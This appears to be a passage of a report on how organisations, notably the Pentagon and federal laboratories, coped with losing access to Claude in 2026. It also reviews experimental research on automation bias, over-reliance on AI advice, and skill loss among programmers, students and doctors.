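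The loss turned out to be less severe. The department's email, which FedScoop obtained, promised to preserve users' history. TechRadar's *Judge blocks Trump crackdown on Anthropic, restoring Claude access* reported that after Lin's injunction, staff regained access along with their earlier conversations and data. Many of them had therefore been unable to reach their work for about a month. That could still be serious for someone with a deadline in the second week of March, and nobody could have known that a judge would intervene.

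The State Department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its internal chatbot with an older model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. TechRadar's *Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available* cites an internal document saying that the chatbot's data now extended only to May 2024. Diplomats who ask about recent events therefore lose capability as well as time. Presumably the department could restore that capability by installing a newer model.

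The ban created work for contractors and research laboratories even where nobody switched Claude off. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that some defence-technology firms began replacing Claude within days because they read their contract requirements strictly. Other organisations did not know whether the ban covered them. Buntz, in *Can your lab still use Claude?* (2026), found that compliance teams were freezing new uses of Claude, separating accounts by contract and testing alternatives. These precautions take staff time even if a laboratory ends up keeping Claude.

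### Preference for a better product

People may also resist losing a tool simply because they like it. An IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was "the best" and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. He said career IT staff hated the order because they had finally made operators comfortable with AI. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline.

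Slow-rolling is ambiguous evidence. Someone might delay because the replacement is worse, because switching is a lot of work, or because the switch may prove unnecessary. The chief information officer delayed for the third reason. If he expected a settlement, waiting made sense even if he thought all the models were equally good.

Michael, by contrast, told reporters that people working with Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. He cited no survey, and officers may hesitate to complain to the department's technology chief about a change he had championed. But his account and the contractor's could both be accurate, since a model can answer quickly but inconsistently. Reuters also conducted its interviews early in the phase-out, while Michael was talking about newer models in September, and models can change a lot in six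 months.

An official who attended the same conference in September told Vincent that he pays for Claude himself and can do in 20 minutes at home what would take him four hours on government systems. He blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which did not let him build agents or use AI inside his inbox. Another company's model with those features might have satisfied him just as well, and Claude might have saved him very little time without them.

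### Inability to do the task

One official told Reuters that staff were now using Microsoft Excel for some tasks that Claude had done, such as querying large datasets. They were slower, but could evidently still do the work. Developers who lost Claude Code were frustrated, but none said they had forgotten how to program. A senior official remarked that they should not rely on a single tool. Reuters heard of no cases of the most serious kind of dependence, in which people can no longer do their work without AI.

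This is weak evidence that skills survived. Few people would tell a reporter that they can no longer do their job, and they may not know it themselves. Someone who builds a query in Excel, for example, might get a wrong total and not notice. An official's report that staff were working by hand doesn't show how many mistakes they made. Most importantly, other models were already available or soon would be. The health department kept ChatGPT and Gemini running, so a programmer who had lost the habit of writing code could use another assistant the next day.

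An organisation can also be unable to do a task that each of its members can do. The BBC's sources called Claude a critical tool for sorting through vast quantities of information. An analyst can read a drone image, but not 10,000 of them in a morning. If commanders come to expect a target list based on all 10,000, removing the model means hiring many more analysts or accepting a shorter list. It is unknown whether this happened over Iran, because the Pentagon kept using Claude there until it had replacements.

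The Pentagon was thus operationally dependent on Claude, but its known losses came mainly from the work of switching to other tools, and also in good part from staff preferring Claude. Nobody has published the number of late reports or the hours staff spent on manual queries, so any estimate of the loss is a guess.

### How quickly Claude became hard to remove

Claude became hard to remove within roughly 8 to 15 months. Trump issued his order just under eight months after the July 2025 contract and about 15 months after Claude was cleared for classified networks. Counting from June 2024 would extend this to 20 months, but the Pentagon's own use through Palantir seems to have begun later.

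Nobody had tried to remove Claude before the order, so it may have become hard to remove well before then. Michael noticed the problem in January. After the American raid on Venezuela early that month, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in it. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael worried that the software might go down or refuse a request during the next operation. He took this concern to Hegseth. Ma's *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (2026) quotes Michael as calling it "a whoa moment for the whole leadership". The contract was then about six months old, and Claude had been on the classified networks for little more than a year.

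The health department could switch Claude off in an evening. It had given Claude to all its staff only in December 2025, so most of them had used it there for less than three months. They also had other assistants, whereas the Pentagon had put Claude inside Maven and had no approved alternative on its classified networks. How much other software relies on a tool probably matters more than how long people have had it, so the two cases don't show that dependence sets in between the third month and the eighth.

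The supplier can make dependence form faster. On a podcast that Ma reported on, Michael said Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department partly because its rivals had been less aggressive in sending engineers to work alongside customers. Such engineers help customers adapt the tool to their own data and routines, which makes it more useful but leaves more to rebuild when the tool is withdrawn.

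### The Energy Department's laboratories

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory could have provided a good test of the effects of withdrawal, because its whole staff had had access to Claude for nearly eight months. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* listed it among the places the order might affect, along with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which does mainly open research. FedScoop added Idaho National Laboratory, which was trying Claude for coding.

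In early March the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Livermore, said that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). The department gave The Hill the same answer on 17 March, more than two weeks after Trump told agencies to stop using the technology immediately.

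A search found no reports of what happened next at Livermore. Staff may have kept Claude throughout, because Lin's injunction suspended the president's order nine days after the department's statement to The Hill. The laboratory may equally have cut off their access for several weeks without announcing it. Even then, staff would probably still have had AI for their most sensitive work, because all three weapons laboratories could already use OpenAI's o3 on a classified network.

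On 3 March, Berkeley Lab's IT department directed staff to guidance on using Claude "in light of recent federal direction" (Van Every, *Anthropic/Claude Usage Update*, 2026). The lab's undated *Cloud Provider Terms of Service* page lists Claude among the models on offer, including Fable, a version Anthropic released in June. Staff therefore had Claude that summer or later. They may have had it all along, or lost it in March and got it back.

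If Livermore did interrupt access, its records could answer many of the questions left open by the Pentagon's experience, including which work was late, how many people switched to another assistant and how many worked without one.

### The June suspension and the case for several suppliers

Anthropic's customers lost access to its newest models for a different reason in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both models from everyone, days after introducing them. According to the Associated Press's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), the government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards that let the model find software flaws. The restrictions ended on 30 June, but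 Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations that the government had approved.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban. They argued that it took the best models away from the people who defend computer systems. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said that companies with early access to Mythos had been using it to find flaws and test their defences. Hardly anyone could have come to depend on models that were a few days old, although some companies had used an earlier preview of Mythos. The executives were mainly complaining about losing a better product and the chance to experiment with it. Their protest shows that people can object strongly to losing a tool before they have had time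 to build routines around it.

Gloster also warned that broad restrictions could push people into "less transparent channels". An employee who loses an approved AI tool and switches to a personal account may get as much done as before, but her employer can no longer see what she enters or check what she gets back.

Michael wants several suppliers to protect against such losses. In March he said that he wanted all the companies' models on the same terms because "I need redundancy". In September he said that depending solely on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because any model might fall behind its competitors. The events of February support his view, since health department staff who lost Claude could open ChatGPT the same day, while the Pentagon's analysts had nothing else approved for classified work.

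Using several suppliers also limits the effect of a bad update, which would affect everybody's work at once if they all relied on one supplier. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic posed a risk partly because it trains Claude and could in theory send updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Any outside company that trains and updates a model has the same power.

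A second contract only partly solves the problem, however. If a laboratory builds its workflows on one model and never tries them on another, it still has to rebuild them when the first model is withdrawn. To switch quickly, it would have to run its important workflows on both models from time to time and fix whatever fails. That costs money every year, even though the first model may never be withdrawn.

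Laboratories can also lose access to models from several suppliers at once. In late June, while Anthropic's new models were still unavailable, OpenAI said that it was limiting its own new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers at the Trump administration's request. A laboratory with contracts with both companies could therefore have been without the latest model from either. Older models presumably remained available, so this would have been an inconvenience for most users, but a wider restriction could do more harm.

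A laboratory can protect itself by keeping some models in-house. Berkeley Lab's *CBorg*, the portal through which its staff use AI, offers ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok alongside freely available models such as Llama, which run on the laboratory's own computers and which no supplier can switch off. These may be less capable than the commercial models, though someone who needs a routine summary might hardly notice. Weapons laboratories would find the arrangement harder to copy, because Berkeley's portal is not cleared for controlled unclassified information, let alone classified material.

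### Learning a new model's faults

A laboratory with a replacement ready still has to consider what its users know about the old model. Kahn, who studies automation bias, told Scientific American that every model fails in its own way, and that people who have worked with one for months learn which questions it handles badly and which answers to double-check. When a new model arrives, Kahn said, they keep checking for the old one's mistakes, although the new one makes different ones.

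A made-up example shows how this can do harm even when the replacement is more accurate. An analyst receives 100 summaries a week from a model that makes ten mistakes in them, eight wrong dates and two confusions between people with similar names. She has learned to check the dates, so she catches eight mistakes and accepts two, an over-reliance rate of 20%. The replacement makes six mistakes, one wrong date and five confused names. If she still checks only the dates, she catches one mistake and accepts five, up from two, and her over-reliance rate rises to 83%. She may also come to trust the new model more than the old one, because the dates she checks are almost always right.

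Kahn described this as a "slightly heightened risk" during the early stages of a change. The Pentagon has published no error counts from before and after the switch that could confirm or refute her worry. She expected the change to affect power users most, because they had built the most elaborate workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses best. Beginners have no such habits to unlearn, but they may not know what to check in either model.

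This creates a difficulty for Michael's policy of using several models, which he wants partly because the leading one changes "every month", or even every week. If the department kept moving its analysts to the leading model, they would keep losing what they had learned about the previous one's faults. It could instead let them stay with a familiar model and have a second one answer the same question, so that they could look hardest at the points where the two disagree. The analysts could then catch a name that only one model confused, but they would miss any mistake that both made.

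## Experiments on whether users catch a tool's mistakes

Experimenters can measure how many of a tool's mistakes people miss, because they plant the mistakes themselves. Psychologists began this work with cockpit automation in the 1990s, and researchers have recently repeated it with physicians who use language models. Professionals often follow wrong advice even in their own field, but how often varies greatly with the task and how researchers measure it.

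### Why people stop checking a good tool

Checking takes time and helps only when the output is wrong. Suppose a check takes three minutes and finds 80% of errors, and each missed error leads to an hour of rework. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a check saves an average of 4.8 minutes of rework (10% of 80% of 60 minutes), more than the three minutes it takes. If a better version of the tool gets only 2% wrong, a check saves slightly less than one minute on average, so someone who wants to save time would be right to stop checking.

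If an undetected error wastes a month of work, say 10,000 minutes, a check saves 160 minutes on average even at the 2% error rate. But the person who spends three minutes checking may be saving that time for a colleague in another division, not for herself. A laboratory therefore can't assume that its staff will check as often as it would want.

After a tool gives a run of correct answers, people turn their attention to other work. They may not notice that they have stopped checking, and so can miss the rare mistake. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on this in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. An engineer who reviews a single AI-written calculation on a quiet afternoon is less likely to miss a mistake than one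 who reviews thirty between meetings. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an early experiment using a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the researchers divided 80 student volunteers into two groups. One group had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and the other had only the flight instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better. Those with it had apparently left much of the monitoring to the computer.

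Users of such an aid can make two kinds of mistake. They make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the tool gave no warning. Suppose an AI assistant flags five lines of a simulation code as faulty. If one of the five is correct and the physicist changes it anyway, she makes an error of commission. If a sixth line is faulty and she never checks it because it wasn't flagged, she makes an error of omission.

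Omissions are harder to prevent. The physicist can check five flagged lines in a few minutes, but to find the sixth, which the assistant missed, she has to read the rest of the code, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save her. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied both wrong advice and missing advice when a tool first fails after working correctly. The recent experiments described below mainly measure responses to wrong advice, so they provide little evidence about what users miss when a tool doesn't flag a problem.

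### When fewer errors are harder to catch

In an invented example, an analyst receives 200 outputs from an AI tool, ten of which are wrong. She accepts six of the wrong ones and rejects 19 of the 190 right ones. Her over-reliance rate is 60%, her under-reliance rate is 10%, and six errors remain in her work.

These rates are realistic. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with advice from an AI model. Even with the most effective of four kinds of support, they agreed with 89.2% of the model's correct answers but recovered from only 47.5% of its wrong ones.

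Now suppose the analyst gets a better tool that makes four mistakes in 200 outputs. She has come to trust it and accepts 90% of its wrong outputs, which leaves 3.6 errors on average. Her work contains 40% fewer errors than before, although she has become much worse at finding the tool's mistakes and now catches two in every thousand outputs, down from 20.

This trade-off is acceptable when errors are easy to fix and roughly equal in harm. If the outputs are summaries of internal meetings, 3.6 small mistakes are better than six. Her employer might ask whether she should keep reviewing them, because without review only 0.4 more errors would get through.

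With these figures, the benefit disappears once the average undetected error does 1.67 times as much harm as before. That could easily happen if the developers removed the obvious mistakes, which she would have caught anyway, and left the subtle ones. The benefit also disappears if the new tool's speed leads her to take on more work. Once she handles more than 333 outputs in the time she used to spend on 200, more errors get through than with the old tool.

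Her greater trust would also let more errors through if the tool got worse. A faulty update, or a new kind of question, might bring the error rate back to ten in 200. If she still accepts 90% of wrong outputs, she will miss nine errors, compared with six when she used the original tool and trusted it less. Where one undetected error could kill someone, even an average of 3.6 is too many, so the laboratory needs a check that does not depend on her attention.

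### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) tested how people respond to AI advice in a national security task. The participants were about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 from each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented only urban adults.

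Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and with some features partly or entirely obscured. After most of their answers, a supposed team member recommended an identification, and they could then keep or change their answer.

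Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it was right. They also varied whether the algorithm or analyst was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. In about one case in nine there was no recommendation, and the participant's first answer was final.

People changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations, most often when the adviser was a well-tested human. When the adviser was still being tested, they followed the AI more often than the human, perhaps because they expected even an unfinished algorithm to do better than a partly trained analyst.

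Horowitz and Kahn gave each participant a score for AI background, which combined knowledge (two quiz questions), familiarity (having heard or read about AI) and experience (programming and using AI applications). Their main result is that, when the advice came from an AI, the estimated probability of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with more and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and only those with a great deal of knowledge can tell when to question it.

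The peak was near the average participant's score. If laboratory staff follow the same curve, a brief introduction to AI could make wary employees more likely to trust it uncritically, and they would become careful only after learning much more.

But changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, since about half of the recommendations were right and following one of those could correct an error. Most participants also had little ability at the task, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser who might do better. They identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have produced 2.5.

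Horowitz and Kahn found some evidence that AI background improved people's judgement as well as affecting how often they changed their answers. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one, instead of the reverse, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is less certain than the rest of the curve, because only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. Horowitz and Kahn also could not randomly assign participants' AI backgrounds. They adjusted for age and education, but people who know a lot about AI may also be more careful in other ways.

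Skill at the task also made a difference. Participants who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer after 18% of the AI's recommendations, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. The successful participants changed about 20% of their answers when the algorithm was described as well tested and 16% when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to people who had done badly in practice.

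### The same task at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They analysed mistakes only for the easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to verify the answer. After wrong advice from the AI, the cadets changed to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the civilians in 18.2%.

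These rates seem to exclude people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and kept their answer, even though they also accepted a wrong output. This probably lowers the civilians' rate more than the cadets', because civilians identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 77% for cadets. The true gap in over-reliance may therefore be wider.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets took part three years after the civilians, when AI was far more familiar, and all came from one American institution. They were also better at the task. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, and neither predicted who would follow wrong advice. That counts against the simplest alternative explanations, but it also means they did not find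 the curve seen in the larger survey. However, the sample was much smaller, and the calculation allowed only for a steady rise or fall with AI background.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often in response to a well-tested adviser as to one still in testing, while the young civilians barely distinguished between the two. It would be useful to know whether a course can teach people to take an adviser's reliability into account, or whether this habit comes from being good enough at the task to manage without the adviser.

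Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance. This is doubtful because only about half of the trials contained correct advice, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes cadets whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

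### Physicians who received wrong advice

Doctors are a better substitute for laboratory scientists than survey participants are, because they are specialists who work with incomplete information and their mistakes have consequences. Researchers have also tested doctors with real language models.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which doctors could choose whether to consult a language model. One group received error-free advice, and the other received some erroneous recommendations. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists the model as ChatGPT-4o and the dates as May to July 2025. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports that the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy and the other group 14 percentage points lower. The difference was 18.3 points for the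 doctors' first-choice diagnosis.

The trial gave both groups AI advice, flawed for one and perfect for the other, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI. AI-Rx nevertheless attributes the loss to "AI exposure". The trial does show that training in AI and the freedom to ignore the tool did not fully protect the doctors from its mistakes.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares doctors' answers with and without a language model across 736 responses. When a doctor's unaided answer was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. The margin of error is wide, from 51% to 78%, probably because there were few such cases. When the doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor adopted the correct answer 64.3% of the time. Greater suspicion of the tool might have lowered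 that rate.

In this study, doctors resisted 92% of wrong advice that came without a supporting citation, but only 35% of wrong advice that came with one. They adopted 77% of correct advice with a citation and 34% without. Doctors were therefore more likely to accept an answer with a citation, whether or not it was right. The citations may not account for the whole difference, because the answers that had them may also have concerned easier questions, sounded more plausible or differed in other ways.

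The finding is relevant to the literature tools that Argonne's scientists wanted most in 2024. These tools attach a reference to nearly every answer, and a busy scientist may treat the reference as proof that the claim is sound. The reference helps her catch a mistake only if she opens the paper and checks whether the claim is in it.

Doctors can also make the same mistake as an AI tool without being influenced by it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions only in a randomly chosen set.

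When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it in 55.8% of the consultations where the suggestions were visible and in 38.8% of those where they weren't. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened without visible suggestions, presumably because the hard cases that misled the assistant also misled the doctors. The tool accounts for at most the remaining 17 percentage points, and that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so it could be due to chance.

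A hospital that wants to know how many wrong diagnoses will get past its doctors needs the 55.8% figure. To decide whether to switch the assistant off, it needs the 17-point figure, because the other mistakes would remain without the assistant. Most experiments have no comparison in which the advice is hidden, so readers can easily blame the tool for errors that people would have made anyway.

In the same experiment, doctors could list up to three diagnoses for each consultation. They included the correct one in 62.3% of consultations when the assistant was hidden and 74.6% when it was visible, so they did better overall with it, even though they may have followed some bad suggestions. The gain might be smaller in ordinary practice, where doctors can consult reference works, which the experiment did not allow. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

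### How quickly trust forms and how quickly it corrects itself

People can come to rely too much on a tool within a single session. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast). The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

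Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the tool's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a manager who looked only at those cases would hardly have seen the value of experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but it still got more than half of the ratings wrong.

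Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show whether those suggestions created their trust or whether they would have followed a wrong suggestion on the very first image. The second possibility is plausible, because many participants in the aircraft experiments changed their answers to follow an adviser with no track record. However, Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People probably have some trust in a tool from the start, and a good record adds to it.

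People can also quickly learn to distrust a bad tool if someone tells them when it is wrong. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the correct answer after each round and adjusted their reliance to the model's accuracy within a few rounds. They did not seem to notice subtle signs of unreliability in how the model argued, so they probably learned mainly from the feedback. A second experiment withheld this feedback because people who act on advice, such as financial or dietary advice, may wait a long time to find out whether it was good.

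Laboratory work provides very uneven feedback on an AI assistant's mistakes. A scientist knows within seconds if the assistant's code crashes, but if the code runs and produces a believable but wrong number, she may find out months later or never. She could therefore learn to be properly suspicious of the assistant's code while trusting its physics far too much.

### From the experiments to laboratory specialists

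The experiments show that expert knowledge helps people catch errors, and some evidence from research computing supports this. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) describes attempts to reproduce published analyses with an AI assistant. In a genomics project, the assistant first used reduced datasets that gave statistically meaningless results. It also misdescribed what groups of genes do and chose unsuitable statistical tests until a biologist corrected it. The paper concludes that researchers without this expertise would probably have accepted several of these errors as valid.

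This is a case study, not an experiment. Nobody planted the errors, so nobody knows how many the biologist missed. She was also working in her own field, and someone new to it would probably have caught fewer.

Laboratory specialists usually have far more time than people in these experiments. A physicist can spend a week on a result, whereas participants in the aircraft experiment had seconds to make their first judgement. But her checks also take longer. Participants could resolve an easy case by comparing the aircraft with a guide, while thoroughly checking a few thousand lines of simulation code could take days. People are more likely to skip a check that takes days, even when they have time for it.

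The planted errors were also much more frequent than they would be in a tool that a laboratory chose to keep. About half of the recommendations in the aircraft task were wrong, as were 30% of those in the main part of the mammogram experiment. Researchers need many errors because they have little time with each participant. The cadets, for example, finished the whole survey in a median of 12 minutes. If rare errors are harder to notice, the experiments underestimate over-reliance in daily work. They may also overestimate it, because a scientist who signs a safety calculation has more reason to be careful than a participant who harms nobody by misidentifying a drawing of an aircraft.

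The effect of using the same tool for months or years is unknown. Specialists may learn where a model is weak, as Kahn believes the Pentagon's heaviest users of Claude did. They may also come to see checking as pointless after thousands of correct answers. An experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot show which effect is stronger or how people perform after they lose the tool.

Laboratories can therefore expect even their experts to accept some wrong outputs, but they should not assume that the rate found in a study of doctors or cadets applies to their own staff. A laboratory could measure its own rate by planting known errors in copies of AI outputs and asking staff to review them. It would need to plant many errors to get a precise estimate. If reviewers accepted six out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. If they accepted 60 out of 100, the range would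 narrow to roughly 50% to 70%.

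## Studies of skill loss after using AI

A radiologist who follows an AI tool's wrong suggestion may still read the next image well without the tool. Few researchers have tested people's skills after taking the tool away, and their evidence that newcomers fail to learn a skill is considerably stronger than their evidence that experts lose one.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

The most useful experiment on newcomers comes from Anthropic and is reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to write two short programs with Trio, a collection of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution on request. The other half had the same instructions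 but no assistant. After at most 35 minutes of programming, everyone took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find faults in code, work out what code did and answer questions about the ideas behind Trio.

According to Anthropic's summary, the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the summary's 17. The assistant saved an average of about two minutes out of 25, but that could be due to chance. It did help people finish, since all 26 of its users completed the second program while four of the others ran out of time.

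The gap was widest on the debugging questions. People without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. This matters for oversight because reviewers have to debug generated code when it gives a strange result.

Of the 52 participants, 29 had been programming for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes the group as mostly junior. The library was new to them. A physicist with 20 years of Fortran experience who has an assistant guide her through an unfamiliar Python library is in much the same position.

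Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by how they had worked with it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
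| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers who had no assistant. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. Asking for explanations does not seem to have slowed people down overall, since the top half finished about a minute sooner than the bottom half. People who handed over everything finished fastest, but only three or four minutes sooner than the top half.

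These results are weak grounds for telling laboratory staff to ask their AI assistants more questions. Participants chose their own way of working, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The groups were also very small. A study would have to assign people to these methods at random to test whether the advice works.

The quiz took place minutes after the task, so it did not measure what people would know a month later. Someone who pasted in code might learn Trio properly later, when the code fails. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because users no longer have to think out a question, but they did not test this.

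Shen and Tamkin's early trials also showed how hard it can be to test people without AI. On the first recruitment platform, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About 25% still did so after stricter warnings. They then moved to another platform and checked the screen recordings. A laboratory that wants to know what its staff can do without AI would also have to supervise the test.

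### Fractions after a quarter of an hour with AI

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested arithmetic with fractions, a skill most adults already have. American volunteers recruited online worked through 12 problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the solutions ready, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had been given the sidebar, whether or not they used it, solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked without it.

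Much of that gap was probably an artefact. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants who were bad at fractions could reach three by copying from the AI. The rule excluded 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In a second experiment, they tested everyone on easy problems before introducing the AI and based exclusions on those results. Among the remaining 585 people, the gap shrank to six points, 71% against 77%, but remained statistically significant.

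The evidence for an effect on persistence is weaker. In the second experiment, people who had been given AI skipped 10% of the final problems and the others skipped 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues report that both effects also appeared in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

As in the Trio experiment, results differed with how people used the tool. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. In both experiments, participants chose how to use the tool.

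The six-point gap may reflect missed practice and lower motivation rather than forgetting, since people don't forget fractions in 15 minutes. The people who worked alone had just practised on 11 problems and seen corrections to their mistakes. Nobody's pay depended on correct answers, so people who had lost access to the AI had little reason to make an effort. The gap might have closed after a few more problems.

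Longer studies of students suggest some effects last. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and others in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, although a version designed to tutor them did less harm. They also cite Barcaui's finding of lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI.

People can also lose the ability to do a task without losing any skill, if they could only do it with AI. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and others in which consultants with no technical background did data science with AI's help but could not do it once the AI was taken away. Wiles and colleagues compared this help to an exoskeleton. The Argonne safety expert who built an instrument-control application with a language model may also be unable to do such work without one.

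### Experienced doctors in Poland and Norway

The main evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

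*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared these unaided examinations with those from before the software arrived. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before its arrival and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about 39 people that they would previously have found. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience. The last examinations took place 12 to 15 weeks after the software arrived, so any loss of skill developed within about three months.

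But the centres changed in other ways during those months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose by 74%, from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking at each bowel. The doctors may have hurried because they had more examinations to do.

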